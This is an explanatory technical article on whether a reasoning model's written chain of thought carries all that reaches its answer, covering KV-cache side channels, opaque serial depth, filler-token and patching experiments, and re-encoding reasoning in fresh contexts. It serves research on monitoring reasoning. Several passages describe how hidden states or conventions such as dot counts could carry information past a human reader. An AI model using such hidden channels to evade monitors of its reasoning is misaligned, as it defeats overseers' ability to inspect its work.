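# Re-encoding a model's written reasoning in a fresh context to create a token bottleneck

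## What passes from the reasoning to the answer besides the words?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. These steps, usually called a chain of thought or written reasoning, improve results on multi-step problems. Developers also search them for mistakes, cheating or harmful plans, on the assumption that the text is closely connected to the answer that follows.

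In an ordinary run, the answer depends on the written reasoning, the question, and numerical states that the model computed while writing the reasoning. Several designs remove the last two influences by giving only the text to a fresh context, which is a new model call that inherits none of the earlier states. The new call has to re-encode the text, which means computing its own states from the words. This creates a token bottleneck, in which the earlier material can influence later output only through the text passed on. The bottleneck's effect depends on what else would reach the answer without it.

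### Tokens, layers and the cache

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, then passes it through a series of layers that each revise it. The vectors at each layer are called hidden states, and there is one for every token position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass at the first layer.

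Attention moves information between positions. At each layer, every position produces three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. A later position compares its query with the keys of earlier positions and takes in their values, weighted by how well the keys match. The earlier keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in what is called the KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with every token of input or output. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) distinguishes the cached vectors, which come from the current context, from the model's weights, which are learned in training.

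Suppose a user asks, "A train leaves at 14:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" The model writes, "95 minutes is 1 hour and 35 minutes. One hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 35 minutes after that is 16:15." It then answers "16:15". While computing that answer, the model attends to both the question and the reasoning. For the word "hour", it reads a key and a value for each attention head at each layer. These reflect both the word itself and whatever the model computed at that position from everything before it, including the 14:40 and the 95 in the question.

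### Two routes around the words

We can picture the whole run as a graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity the model computes from it. A causal cut is a set of points in this graph such that every path from the question to the answer passes through at least one of them. The words of the reasoning do not form a causal cut, because two routes go around them. If they did, fixing the words would fix everything the question could contribute to the answer.

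The direct route runs from the question to the answer. At the answer position, the model can attend to "14:40" and "95 minutes" in the question and do the sum again, or for the first time, without using the written steps.

The other route is the hidden-state side channel. When the model processes the first word of its reasoning, "95", it has already read the question and may already have worked out that the train arrives after four o'clock. A reader couldn't learn this from the word "95", but the keys and values stored at that position can carry the result, and the model can read it from them at the answer position.

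Hiding the question from the model at answer time prevents the answer from drawing on it directly, but information about the question can still reach the answer through the model's internal states at the reasoning positions, which were computed with the question in context. This side channel has far more capacity than the text. DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 129,000, so one token can carry at most 17 bits. At the same position, the model holds a vector of about 7,000 numbers at each of some 60 layers.

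### The depth limit

The side channel can carry a lot of information, but it allows only a limited number of sequential computation steps. In a standard transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer's hidden state depends on states from the layer below, at the same position and earlier ones. Information returns from a higher layer to a lower one only when the model samples a token at the top layer and takes it as input at the bottom. A path that avoids sampled tokens therefore moves up a layer with each step. In a 60-layer model, it passes through at most 60 layers, whether the written reasoning is ten tokens long or ten thousand. A calculation that needs more dependent steps than the layers can perform has to pass intermediate results through tokens.

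Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, used this argument to explain why reading the written reasoning should help with oversight of hard tasks. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made the argument precise. They treat the model as a circuit of elementary operations, each with at most two inputs, and define its depth as the length of the longest chain of operations in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such chain between two points that a person can interpret, such as two tokens. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* steps, because the additions can run in parallel as a tree. For a transformer with *L* layers, vectors of width *D* and a context of *T* tokens, opaque serial depth therefore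 grows as *L* × (log *T* + log *D*).

For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, their bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* operations, where *T* is the context length in tokens. That comes to 11,662 at the longest context the model supports, and doubling the context adds only 20. These figures limit what the architecture permits and do not measure how many human-sized reasoning steps fit into one pass.

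*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) refines the measure by specifying when a token counts as an interpretable point. The model must have learned in pre-training to produce ordinary human material there, such as text or code, its vocabulary must not have grown beyond that material, and nobody may have altered the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. The measure closely follows the number of layers across open-weight models, and none of those that reason in text exceeds 17,000. An entire run has the same depth as one pass at full context length, even if the system replaces its history with a written summary partway through. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not affect the count, even where it makes the reasoning illegible, so the depth limit shows that long serial work must pass through tokens but does not guarantee that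 a reader can follow it there.

Other architectures can weaken or remove the limit. A looped transformer runs its layers several times before it emits a token. Huginn, the model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), is one example, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that Huginn improves on reasoning benchmarks with up to 50 loops. Looped models normally store separate keys and values for each layer in each loop. The third loop at one token then reads the keys and values that the third loop stored at earlier tokens, so the depth stays at the number of loops times the depth of one loop.

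When loops share a cache, results can travel from late computation back to early computation without passing through any word. Suppose a model makes eight loops per token but has only four cache slots, so that loop 5 overwrites what loop 1 stored. At the next token, loop 1 reads the output of the previous token's loop 5. The model builds on it for four more loops and stores the result where the following token's loop 1 will read it. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that depth in such a design grows linearly with the number of tokens. The same holds for models that feed their final hidden state back in as the next input, so a thousand such steps give a thousand times the depth of one pass.

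OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the computation graph of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's written reasoning is nonetheless substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors, and they consider the cause unclear. For a design with a shared cache, readers would also need to know whether a depth figure is per token or over the whole output, since the two would be very different.

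### Evidence that models use the side channel

The clearest evidence that trained models use a route the architecture permits comes from text with no content. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put filler (rows of dots, counting sequences or the alphabet) between a question and the point where the model must answer. The questions were short but needed an intermediate result, for example the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2, another large open-weight model, from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 gained less on other tasks, going from 54% to 72% when it had to add a number to one recalled fact, and only from 21% to 24% when it had to add two recalled facts. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, as one would expect if the extra positions help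 only when they can attend to the question.

Without filler, up to 15.8% of DeepSeek V3's attention at the answer position went to the question. With filler, that share fell to 3–4% at the same layer, and the filler tokens received 13% when there were ten of them and 18% when there were a hundred. The filler positions themselves attended to the question.

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on what these positions held by transplanting parts of the KV cache between questions. They formed 500 pairs of questions that shared the number to be added but differed in the fact to be recalled. In each pair, they replaced the cache entries at one question's filler positions with the corresponding entries from the other question, the donor. With a hundred dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer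 in 13% of the pairs. On 409 pairs of equation problems, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The model's output changed in about 35% of cases, but it matched the donor's answer in only 6%.

The location of the information also mattered. In a test with two recalled facts, Brauer and colleagues transplanted only the 12 positions where they could most often decode the first fact, which produced 93% of the effect of replacing the whole filler region. The other 41 positions had little effect.

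The dots are the same in both runs, so the words cannot explain the change and the experiment isolates the side channel. It also shows that the side channel competes with the direct route, because the model could still read its own question during the transplant, which may be why full swaps were rare. The depth limit also showed up on the equation problems, where the intermediate values appeared at the filler positions in the same order, from earlier to later layers, as in a single pass without filler. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. On this reading, dots let the model do more work in parallel but do not let it carry out a longer chain of steps, although Brauer and colleagues describe the comparison as a visual one on a single task.

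These results all come from models that were not reasoning in words. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have no reinforcement training for written reasoning. Kimi K2.5 has had that training and also gained from filler, but only with its usual reasoning suppressed. It is an open question whether reasoning models use the side channel in a similar way when they can write freely.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, studied a case closer to ordinary reasoning. They used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another and measures the effect on the output. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. In one run the model wrote out its reasoning, and in another it was told to answer the same question directly. LLaMA got 84.6% right with reasoning and 8.7% when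 answering directly, while Qwen got 89.2% and 19.8%. They then copied the state of a single reasoning token into the last position of the direct run, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

For 99.5% of the problems with LLaMA and 99.7% with Qwen, at least one such patch led to the right answer, including problems that the original reasoning had got wrong. This is a generous standard, because a 150-token solution in a 32-layer model allows about 2,400 attempts. Averaged over all patches at a given layer, the success rate was between 18% and 33% for LLaMA and between 24% and 35% for Qwen, not far above Qwen's rate with no patch. The content of the patched states also mattered. When random vectors of the same size replaced the states behind successful patches, only 20.7% of those patches still worked.

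The result is also hard to interpret because the model keeps writing after the patch, often producing a full solution. The patched states may therefore contain the solution, or only enough to prompt the model to work it out. States taken from verbs and from names of people or things worked best, with success rates of 36% to 47%. Those from numbers used in the arithmetic worked in only 12% or 13% of cases and tended to produce short, wrong answers. One would expect this pattern if many patches transfer a tendency to work step by step, and the model then reaches the answer through the new text it writes.

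A different use of patching removes information to see what the answer loses. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, start from a prompt that includes reasoning, overwrite the hidden states at the reasoning positions with states from a prompt without it, and record how far the log-probability of a reference answer drops. They repeat this at an equal number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning, as a control. The CoT Mediation Index at a given layer is

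(reasoning drop − control drop) ÷ (reasoning drop + control drop),

with negative values set to zero and small floors to keep noise from producing large ratios. If the patch at the reasoning positions costs 3 units of log-probability and the control costs 1, the index is 0.5. One minus the index is the "bypass" score.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the index averaged across layers was low for every model. It was highest for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, at 0.123, followed by 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained for reasoning. The much larger phi-4 scored 0.0065, and Qwen3-4B scored zero. The index also varied by problem. On twenty GSM8K questions with DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, five scored zero and one reached 0.868.

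These figures are weak evidence about what reasoning models do. Each set contains only ten or twenty questions, and the "reasoning" comes from the datasets, not from the tested model. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the reasoning is just the phrase "Let's think step by step", so the near-total bypass is unsurprising. Two models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, have identical results in every column, which looks like a copying error. Even an accurate zero would be ambiguous because, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues explain, a model may read the reasoning in its early layers and move the relevant information to other positions, in which case patching the reasoning positions at a later layer would have no effect.

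Patching can show that a hidden state is sufficient to change an answer, or that an answer depends on the state under the conditions of the experiment. Neither result shows how much the state contributes in a normal run. Patching also replaces the whole hidden state, which encodes both the written word and anything else the model computed there. A high mediation index therefore shows that the answer draws on the reasoning positions, but not whether it draws on the words or on the side channel. Separating the two requires keeping the words constant while varying the states. The filler transplants do this for dots, but none of these three studies does it for reasoning that a model wrote in meaningful sentences.

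### Reasoning tokens as state

The evidence so far concerns influence that doesn't pass through the words. Turning to the words themselves, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that reasoning tokens store the state of a computation. They compare this to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down whatever helps in the next interval, which might be intermediate results, abbreviations or private marks, and would leave out most of the thinking in between.

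Formally, the model is a function *M* that takes the whole sequence so far, *S*ₖ, and returns one token, which is appended to *S*ₖ to form *S*ₖ₊₁. Only the sequence persists from one step to the next. The KV cache isn't a separate channel in this account, because the model could recompute it from the tokens. But *S*₀ is the user's question, and every later state includes it. The question and the reasoning together therefore carry everything that reaches the answer, so the reasoning alone is not a causal cut.

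Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between state and explanation with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), in which each term is a sum of products of the earlier ones. A program that appends one term at a time needs the first five to produce 42, but the list does not show the rule. If a program worked out two terms at a time and wrote down only the second, its list would have gaps. A program could also add 10 to every term it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which is equally useful to the program but misleading to anyone else. Written reasoning could similarly omit steps that mattered or use words in a sense that readers do not share.

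The example proves that this is possible but gives little evidence of how often language models do it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a token is a snapshot of part of the computation, but they are more hopeful about the text as a whole. Models learn to write by imitating people, and people's written reasoning often sets out the steps that lead to a conclusion, so a model's may too. They expect this to become less reliable if developers greatly scale up training that rewards reasoning only for being useful.

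## When does re-reading the same text in a fresh context change anything?

If a model can recompute its KV cache from the tokens, as Levy and colleagues assume, then giving the text to a fresh context changes nothing by itself. Suppose the model that solved the train problem stops just before its answer. The software deletes the cache and gives the question and reasoning to a new call of the same model. The new call runs the same weights over the same tokens, so it computes the same keys and values. The direct route and the hidden-state side channel are both available again, and the answer should be the same as it would have been without the interruption.

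Because attention only looks backwards, the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) sets out. Write *w* for the weights, *q* for the question and *c*₁, *c*₂, … for the tokens of the reasoning. The hidden states at the *i*-th reasoning token are then

*h*ᵢ = *F*(*w*, *q*, *c*₁, …, *c*ᵢ),

where *F* stands for the model's layers. It makes no difference whether the model generated *c*ᵢ or received it as input. Sampling involves chance, but a random draw affects later states only through the token it selects.

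### Deleting the cache and recomputing it

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six open-weight models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens with a cache, then did so again without one, running the whole sequence from the beginning for every new token. Both runs used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. All six models produced the same 30 tokens both ways, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

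To make a key, a layer normalises the hidden state it receives, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and rotates the result by an angle that depends on the token's position. It computes values similarly, but without the rotation. In every layer with ordinary attention, the recalculated keys and values matched the stored ones bit for bit.

Qasim and colleagues' general result is that the hidden states at any one layer, taken across all positions, determine the model's output distribution. At the input to the first layer, each hidden state is just the vector the model looks up for that token, so the tokens determine everything the layers compute. They use the result to save memory, storing one 5 KB vector per token for Gemma 3 4B instead of 136 KB of keys and values. A single vector per token is enough to recompute the keys and values at every layer only if it is the input to the first layer, and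 in that case storing the token's ID would work just as well.

The test covered only thirty tokens and left out larger models and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components. Recomputing the states from the text gives the same result only if the new call processes the text in the same way as the old one. In 29 of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers, for example, a position can attend only to a window of recent tokens. When Qasim and colleagues recomputed the states without reproducing the window's mask and position encoding, accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing.

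### Rounding, batching and tokenisation

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. Cached and uncached runs often use different orders. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, argue that this makes the two kinds of run fundamentally different at 16-bit precision. They gave GSM8K problems to LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B and generated up to 128 tokens per run. All 31,500 pairs of cached and uncached runs diverged. At 32-bit precision, with 600 problems per model, no token changed.

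The 32-bit result supports the claim that the text determines the states, but the 16-bit results are harder to accept. In the main experiment, the average KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, was between 10.7 and 12.8. In a separate comparison of the two precisions, it was only 0.11 to 0.12 for the same models at 16 bits, with about 1% of tokens changed. Some of the gap may arise because two runs continue from different texts once a token has changed. But most pairs already differed at the first generated token, which a 1% rate would not produce, so the two programs probably differed in more than rounding.

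Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, give a better idea of the noise in ordinary use. Their method lets a customer check that a company is running the model it advertises. The customer feeds the prompt and the company's output through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, and works out which token that copy would have chosen at each position with the same random seed. This amounts to re-encoding with the question present. They tested three models, including Qwen3-8B, on outputs of up to 512 tokens, and varied the GPUs and how the work was split between them. More than 98% of the tokens matched.

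Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception to the formula above. Karvonen and colleagues note that the components a token passes through can depend on the other requests the server is processing, so identical requests can produce different outputs even with greedy decoding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines this problem. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 greedy runs on the same input. On fixed hardware, software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size can remove much of this variation. The noise carries no information from the call that wrote the reasoning, but an experiment on re-encoding has to find an effect larger than the noise.

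The tokens can also change when a program passes the text as a string of characters. The model might have written "until" as two tokens, "un" and "til", whereas the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, would turn the same string into one. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, call this retokenization drift. Their *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option that returns the exact token numbers, so that a second call can receive the same tokens.

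### What a hand-off has to change

The formula implies that a hand-off can change the answer by more than noise only if it withholds the question, withholds some of the earlier text, uses different weights or alters the words. These changes affect the two routes differently.

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) train a model to write reasoning from which it must then predict the answer with the question removed. Removing the question means it can influence the answer only through the written reasoning. When the model predicts the answer, it can't attend to the question, and it computes its states at the reasoning positions from the reasoning alone.

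A system working on a long problem may instead keep the question and drop old reasoning. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (*MEMENTO*, 2026) train models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. In one experiment, they discard the cache after each summary and re-encode the prompt and summaries without the blocks. The words of the summaries stay the same, but their hidden states change because the blocks no longer precede them. This creates a token bottleneck for the contents of the blocks but not for the question, which the model can still read.

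A second model with different weights computes different states from the same tokens, so anything the first model computed at the reasoning positions but did not write down is lost. But if the second model also receives the question, it can ignore the reasoning and solve the problem itself. Different weights therefore create a bottleneck only if the question is also withheld. Viteri and colleagues do this by giving Llama's reasoning, without the question, to Mistral, Phi and GPT-2. Experiments that replace a trained model's cache with one from a frozen model also rely on the difference in weights.

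Rewording the reasoning removes whatever depended on the exact choice of tokens, but the model can still see the question unless the designer removes it. Small alterations count as rewording. For example, moving the reasoning from the model's own turn into a user's message changes the markers around it, which are also tokens.

Other designs shorten the context without re-encoding anything. Kontonis and colleagues' main method hides each block once its summary is complete but keeps the summary's cache entries, which the model computed while it could still read the block. *HybridThinker* (2026) uses memory tokens instead of a written summary. It inserts the same fixed set of tokens after every reasoning step, keeps their cache entries as a compressed record of the step, and drops the step itself a few steps later. It keeps the question's cache throughout. *AbridgeKV* (2026) similarly compresses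 reasoning into the cache entries of learned pause tokens.

Hiding the original text while keeping such entries may remove very little. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts produce different hidden states, so the states identify the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* reports that GPT-2 meets all the conditions of the proof. These results concern what someone could recover in principle, and later layers may use only part of it.

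The table compares these designs, along with factored decomposition, which splits a question into subquestions and answers each in its own context.

| Design | What the answerer receives | Direct route | Hidden-state side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | Question and reasoning, with the original cache | Open | Open |
| Same model re-encodes everything | Question and reasoning as text | Open | Open, because the states come out the same |
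| Different model re-encodes everything | Question and reasoning as text | Open | Closed to the writer's states, but the new model computes its own with the question in view |
| Same model re-encodes reworded reasoning | Question and new wording as text | Open | Closed to the old states, but the new ones also reflect the question |
| Question withheld | Reasoning as text | Closed | Closed |
| Factored decomposition | One subquestion, and any earlier answers it needs, as text | Closed for the rest of the question | Closed for the rest of the question |
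| Restart with summaries | Question and summaries as text | Open for the question, closed for the dropped reasoning | Open for the question, closed for the dropped reasoning |
| In-place masking | Question and summaries, with the original cache | Open for the question, closed for the hidden reasoning | Open for both |
| Memory or pause tokens | Question and special tokens, with the original cache | Open for the question, closed for dropped steps | Open for both |

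Short descriptions of these systems can obscure the difference between a restart and in-place masking, so a reader checking for a token bottleneck needs to find out what happens to the cache. *AbridgeKV* describes the method of Kontonis and colleagues as continuing from the summaries alone, and groups it with InftyThink and The Markovian Thinker. Kontonis and colleagues explain that the other two rebuild the context from text and discard the old cache, whereas their own method keeps the summary's cache entries.

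### A limit on what can reach the answer

Let *Q* be the question, *C* the text passed on and *A* the answer, treated as random variables. The text is a token bottleneck for the question if

P(*A* | *Q*, *C*) = P(*A* | *C*).

In other words, once you know the text, learning the question doesn't help you predict the answer any better. Viteri and colleagues build this condition into their training. They score the correct answer by summing the log-probability of each of its tokens given the reasoning and the answer's earlier tokens, but not the question.

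The condition limits how much the answer can reveal about the question. The mutual information I(*Q*; *A*) is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the entropy H(*C*) is the average uncertainty about the text before anyone reads it. The information that the answer and the text together give about the question can be split up in two ways:

I(*Q*; *A*, *C*) = I(*Q*; *C*) + I(*Q*; *A* | *C*) = I(*Q*; *A*) + I(*Q*; *C* | *A*).

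The bottleneck makes I(*Q*; *A* | *C*) zero, and I(*Q*; *C* | *A*) cannot be negative. Nor can the text reveal more about the question than its own entropy. It follows that

I(*Q*; *A*) ≤ I(*Q*; *C*) ≤ H(*C*).

In an ordinary run, I(*Q*; *A* | *C*) may be greater than zero, but its value does not distinguish the direct route from the side channel. If a restart keeps the question but drops old reasoning, the same argument applies to the dropped reasoning, with every quantity conditioned on the question.

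The limit applies to information about the question, not to what the answerer learned in training. If the text passed on is "the capital of Australia", the answerer can supply "Canberra" from its weights. The text may also contain the finished answer, which the answerer then only has to repeat. This repetition, called copy-through, fully satisfies the condition.

### Bits in the text and bits in the cache

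The summaries in Kontonis and colleagues' training data average 194 tokens, for blocks that average about 1,150. Qwen3-8B, one of several models they trained on this data, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens according to Qwen's published configuration, so one token can carry at most log₂ 151,936 ≈ 17.2 bits. A 194-token summary can therefore carry at most about 3,340 bits, or 417 bytes.

Readable text carries much less than this, because most token sequences are not sentences. If each token of a summary carried one bit on average, the whole summary would carry 194 bits.

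Even so, the limit is loose for most questions. A 100-token question contains at most about 1,720 bits, so the writer could copy it word for word into the summary and leave the answerer to solve it from scratch. The answer to a four-option multiple-choice question needs only two bits. In these cases, the bottleneck helps mainly because everything the answerer learns about the question has to appear in text that people can inspect, and the amount of text matters less.

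In Viteri and colleagues' experiments with Wikipedia articles, the text passed on is shorter than the passage the model has to predict, so the model writing it cannot simply copy the passage. On question-answering tasks, the reasoning has ample room for the answer, but they argue that the model cannot reliably work out a hard answer while it reads the question, so it has to use the reasoning. This argument is plausible for GSM8K, where Llama 3.1 8B gets few problems right without written steps, but weaker for questions a model can answer in a single pass.

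The cache is far larger. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers at 16 bits per number. For one position, that comes to

36 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 16 = 1,179,648 bits,

or about 68,500 times the most that the token itself can carry. The 194 positions of an average summary take up about 229 million bits.

These figures count bits of storage, which is a poor measure of how much information the cache holds. The prompt, the text and the weights determine every number in it. For example, a 100-token prompt, a first block of 1,150 tokens and its 194-token summary total 1,444 tokens, which can carry at most about 24,900 bits. The cache entries for the summary cannot contain more information than that about the text, although they occupy more than 9,000 times as much memory. They can still contain much of what the 3,340-bit summary leaves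 out of the prompt and the block, along with results the model has already worked out from them. A fresh call can rebuild all of this from the full text but not from the summary alone.

Later computation uses an even smaller share, but that share is difficult to estimate from the stored numbers because dimensions that look negligible can still affect the output. Qasim and colleagues examined the matrices that determine how strongly one position attends to another. In two small models with 64 numbers per key, about 20 dimensions accounted for 90% of the matrices' strength on average. But when the team kept only 32 of the 64 dimensions, with more than 95% of the strength, no more than 15% of the generated tokens matched the original output.

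### A hundred dots with and without the question

Suppose a model is asked "What is the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon?" and its only reasoning is a hundred dots, each a single token. The correct answer is 74 + 6 = 80. The dots may well help the model reach it, since similar filler improved DeepSeek V3's accuracy in experiments by Brauer and colleagues.

Now the software deletes the cache and gives the question and the hundred dots to a new call of the same model. The hidden state at the fiftieth dot depends on the weights, the question and the first fifty dots, just as before. The new call therefore recomputes whatever the model had computed there about tungsten and carbon, and the answer stays the same apart from numerical noise.

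If the new call receives the dots without the question, the state at the fiftieth dot depends only on the weights and the fifty dots. It would be the same if the question had been about oxygen and neon, whose atomic numbers add up to 18. If the model is then told to reply with a number, it is equally likely to reply "80" in both cases. The text is the same for every question, so H(*C*) is zero and the answer can carry no information about the question.

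If the software instead hides the question but keeps the original cache entries for the dots, the answer can still depend on the question. The answerer again attends only to a hundred dots, but their keys and values differ between the tungsten question and the oxygen question. The text carries zero bits, while the cache entries take up about 118 million bits of storage in a model the size of Qwen3-8B.

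Dots can also carry information through a bottleneck that lets only text pass, if their number can vary. A row of one to a hundred dots can carry up to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. A writer and an answerer that had learned the same convention could use eighty dots to mean 80, while an ordinary reader would see only a row of dots.

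## What happens when the answerer sees the reasoning but not the question?

If the answerer (the model call that produces the answer) receives only the reasoning, the reasoning must contain whatever the answerer needs to know about the question. Researchers tried this setup before reasoning models existed, first with small classifiers as the answerer and later with programs that ran the written reasoning as code.

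### Classifiers and solvers

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected human explanations for a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and a model has to decide which. One network read both sentences, chose a label and then explained it, and it got 83.96% right. In another design, one network wrote an explanation from the two sentences and a separate classifier chose the label from the explanation alone. This design got 81.59% right, or 81.71% when the explanation network used attention, a little over two points lower than the network that chose the label from the sentences.

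Accuracy fell only slightly, partly because annotators usually phrased their explanations in a way that made the label clear, even though a sentence like "A woman is a person" could explain why one pair agrees or why another conflicts. A classifier that saw only a human explanation picked the right label 96.83% of the time. A correct label was therefore weak evidence of a good explanation. When Camburu and colleagues graded a sample from 100 test pairs by hand, explanations from the better of the networks that wrote the explanation first scored 64.27% for correctness. The network that chose its label first scored 34.68%. Both scores were well below the accuracy of the labels.

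Some annotators had joined the two sentences, as in "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]". A classifier that reads such an explanation sees the whole question again. Camburu and colleagues searched for these templates and collected new explanations for the 11% that matched. The training set for *NILE* (2020), a later system for the same task, leaves out every example whose explanation contains the full text of either sentence, though this filter catches only word-for-word copies.

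Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced the classifier with a deterministic solver. A language model translates the question into a formal language such as Python, and an interpreter runs the result. For the train problem, the model might write a program that sets the departure to 880 minutes after midnight, adds 95 and converts the total back to a clock time. The interpreter receives the program without the question and can only execute it, so it cannot guess the answer. Lyu and colleagues reported that their method was more accurate than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on nine of ten benchmarks.

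A solver guarantees that the answer follows from the program, but this helps only if the program represents the question correctly. *Logic-LM* (2023) acknowledges this limitation in its own solver-based method. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives an example in which a solver cannot confirm that "Harry gains knowledge" because the translation left out that Harry is a person and Walden is a book. A language model reading the same text would supply both facts from its weights. This makes it more capable than a solver, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of the answer came from the text. A program may be little more than the question in another notation, which is harmless when the solver's steps can be inspected. If a language model solves a restated question in its hidden states, those steps don't appear in the text.

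### How Markovian training works

Viteri and colleagues keep the reasoning in ordinary language and use one model both to write it and to answer from it. For a question *q*, a reasoning text *c* and an answer *a*, the model's probabilities factor as

P(*c*, *a* | *q*) = *u*(*c* | *q*) × *π*(*a* | *c*).

Here *u* is the model as writer and *π* is the model as answerer. They share the same weights and differ only in their inputs. In an ordinary run, the second factor would be *π*(*a* | *q*, *c*).

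The reward measures how much the text helps to predict the correct answer, compared with what the model could do before training:

*R* = ln *π*(*a* | *c*) − ln *π*′(*a* | *c*′),

where *π*′ is a frozen copy of the original model and *c*′ is that copy's own reasoning. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 after reading its text, and the frozen model gives it 0.06 after reading its own, the reward is ln 10, or about 2.3.

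Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which works out how a small change to each weight would change the score. Here the writer's influence on the answer passes through sampled tokens. A small change to the weights shifts the probability of each token, but the sampled token either stays the same or jumps to a different one. There is no gradual change in the text for the calculation to follow. Viteri and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, which makes whole texts more or less likely according to how well they score. The gradient of the expected reward has two terms:

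∇E[*R*] = E[*R* ∇ln *u*(*c* | *q*) + ∇*R*].

The first term makes high-scoring texts more likely. The second holds each text fixed and trains the model to predict the answer from it. Standard methods leave out the second term because their reward does not depend on the weights. Leaving it out here lowered accuracy on an addition task from 98.0% to 81.0%, although accuracy on GSM8K rose from 57.1% to 62.2%.

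Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program draws a question with its correct answer. The model writes several reasoning texts for it, and the frozen copy writes one.
2. The program removes the question. For each text *c*ᵢ, the model computes *r*ᵢ = ln *π*(*a* | *c*ᵢ), and the frozen copy computes the corresponding value *b* for its own text.
3. The program subtracts *b* from every *r*ᵢ, then rescales the results to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
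4. The update makes texts with positive scores more likely and texts with negative scores less likely, and improves the prediction of the answer from the texts. A penalty keeps the writer's choice of words close to that of the frozen model.

Every text in a round answers the same question, so they all share the same *b*, which cancels when the program subtracts the mean in step 3. In the published loop, the frozen model therefore affects training only through the penalty. Viteri and colleagues rely on that penalty to discourage private codes, because a strange string of tokens would be very unlikely under the original model.

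### What hiding the question costs

Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and trained another version that could see the question when answering. Besides GSM8K, they used the addition task (sums of fifteen numbers), SVAMP (short word problems), and two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (many academic subjects). They limited the reasoning to 50 tokens for SVAMP and ARC-Challenge, 100 for GSM8K, and 150 for addition and MMLU.

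| Task | Before training | Question visible | Question hidden | Change from hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% | −6.2 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% | +1.3 |
| Addition | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | +1.0 |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% | −13.2 |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% | −1.0 |
| Average | 19.2% | 70.2% | 66.6% | −3.6 |

The average loss is small, but most of it comes from MMLU. Without MMLU, the average loss would be 1.2 points. The differences on ARC-Challenge, addition and SVAMP are within the reported margins of error, which are about 2 to 6 points for each figure. The losses on GSM8K and MMLU are larger than their margins.

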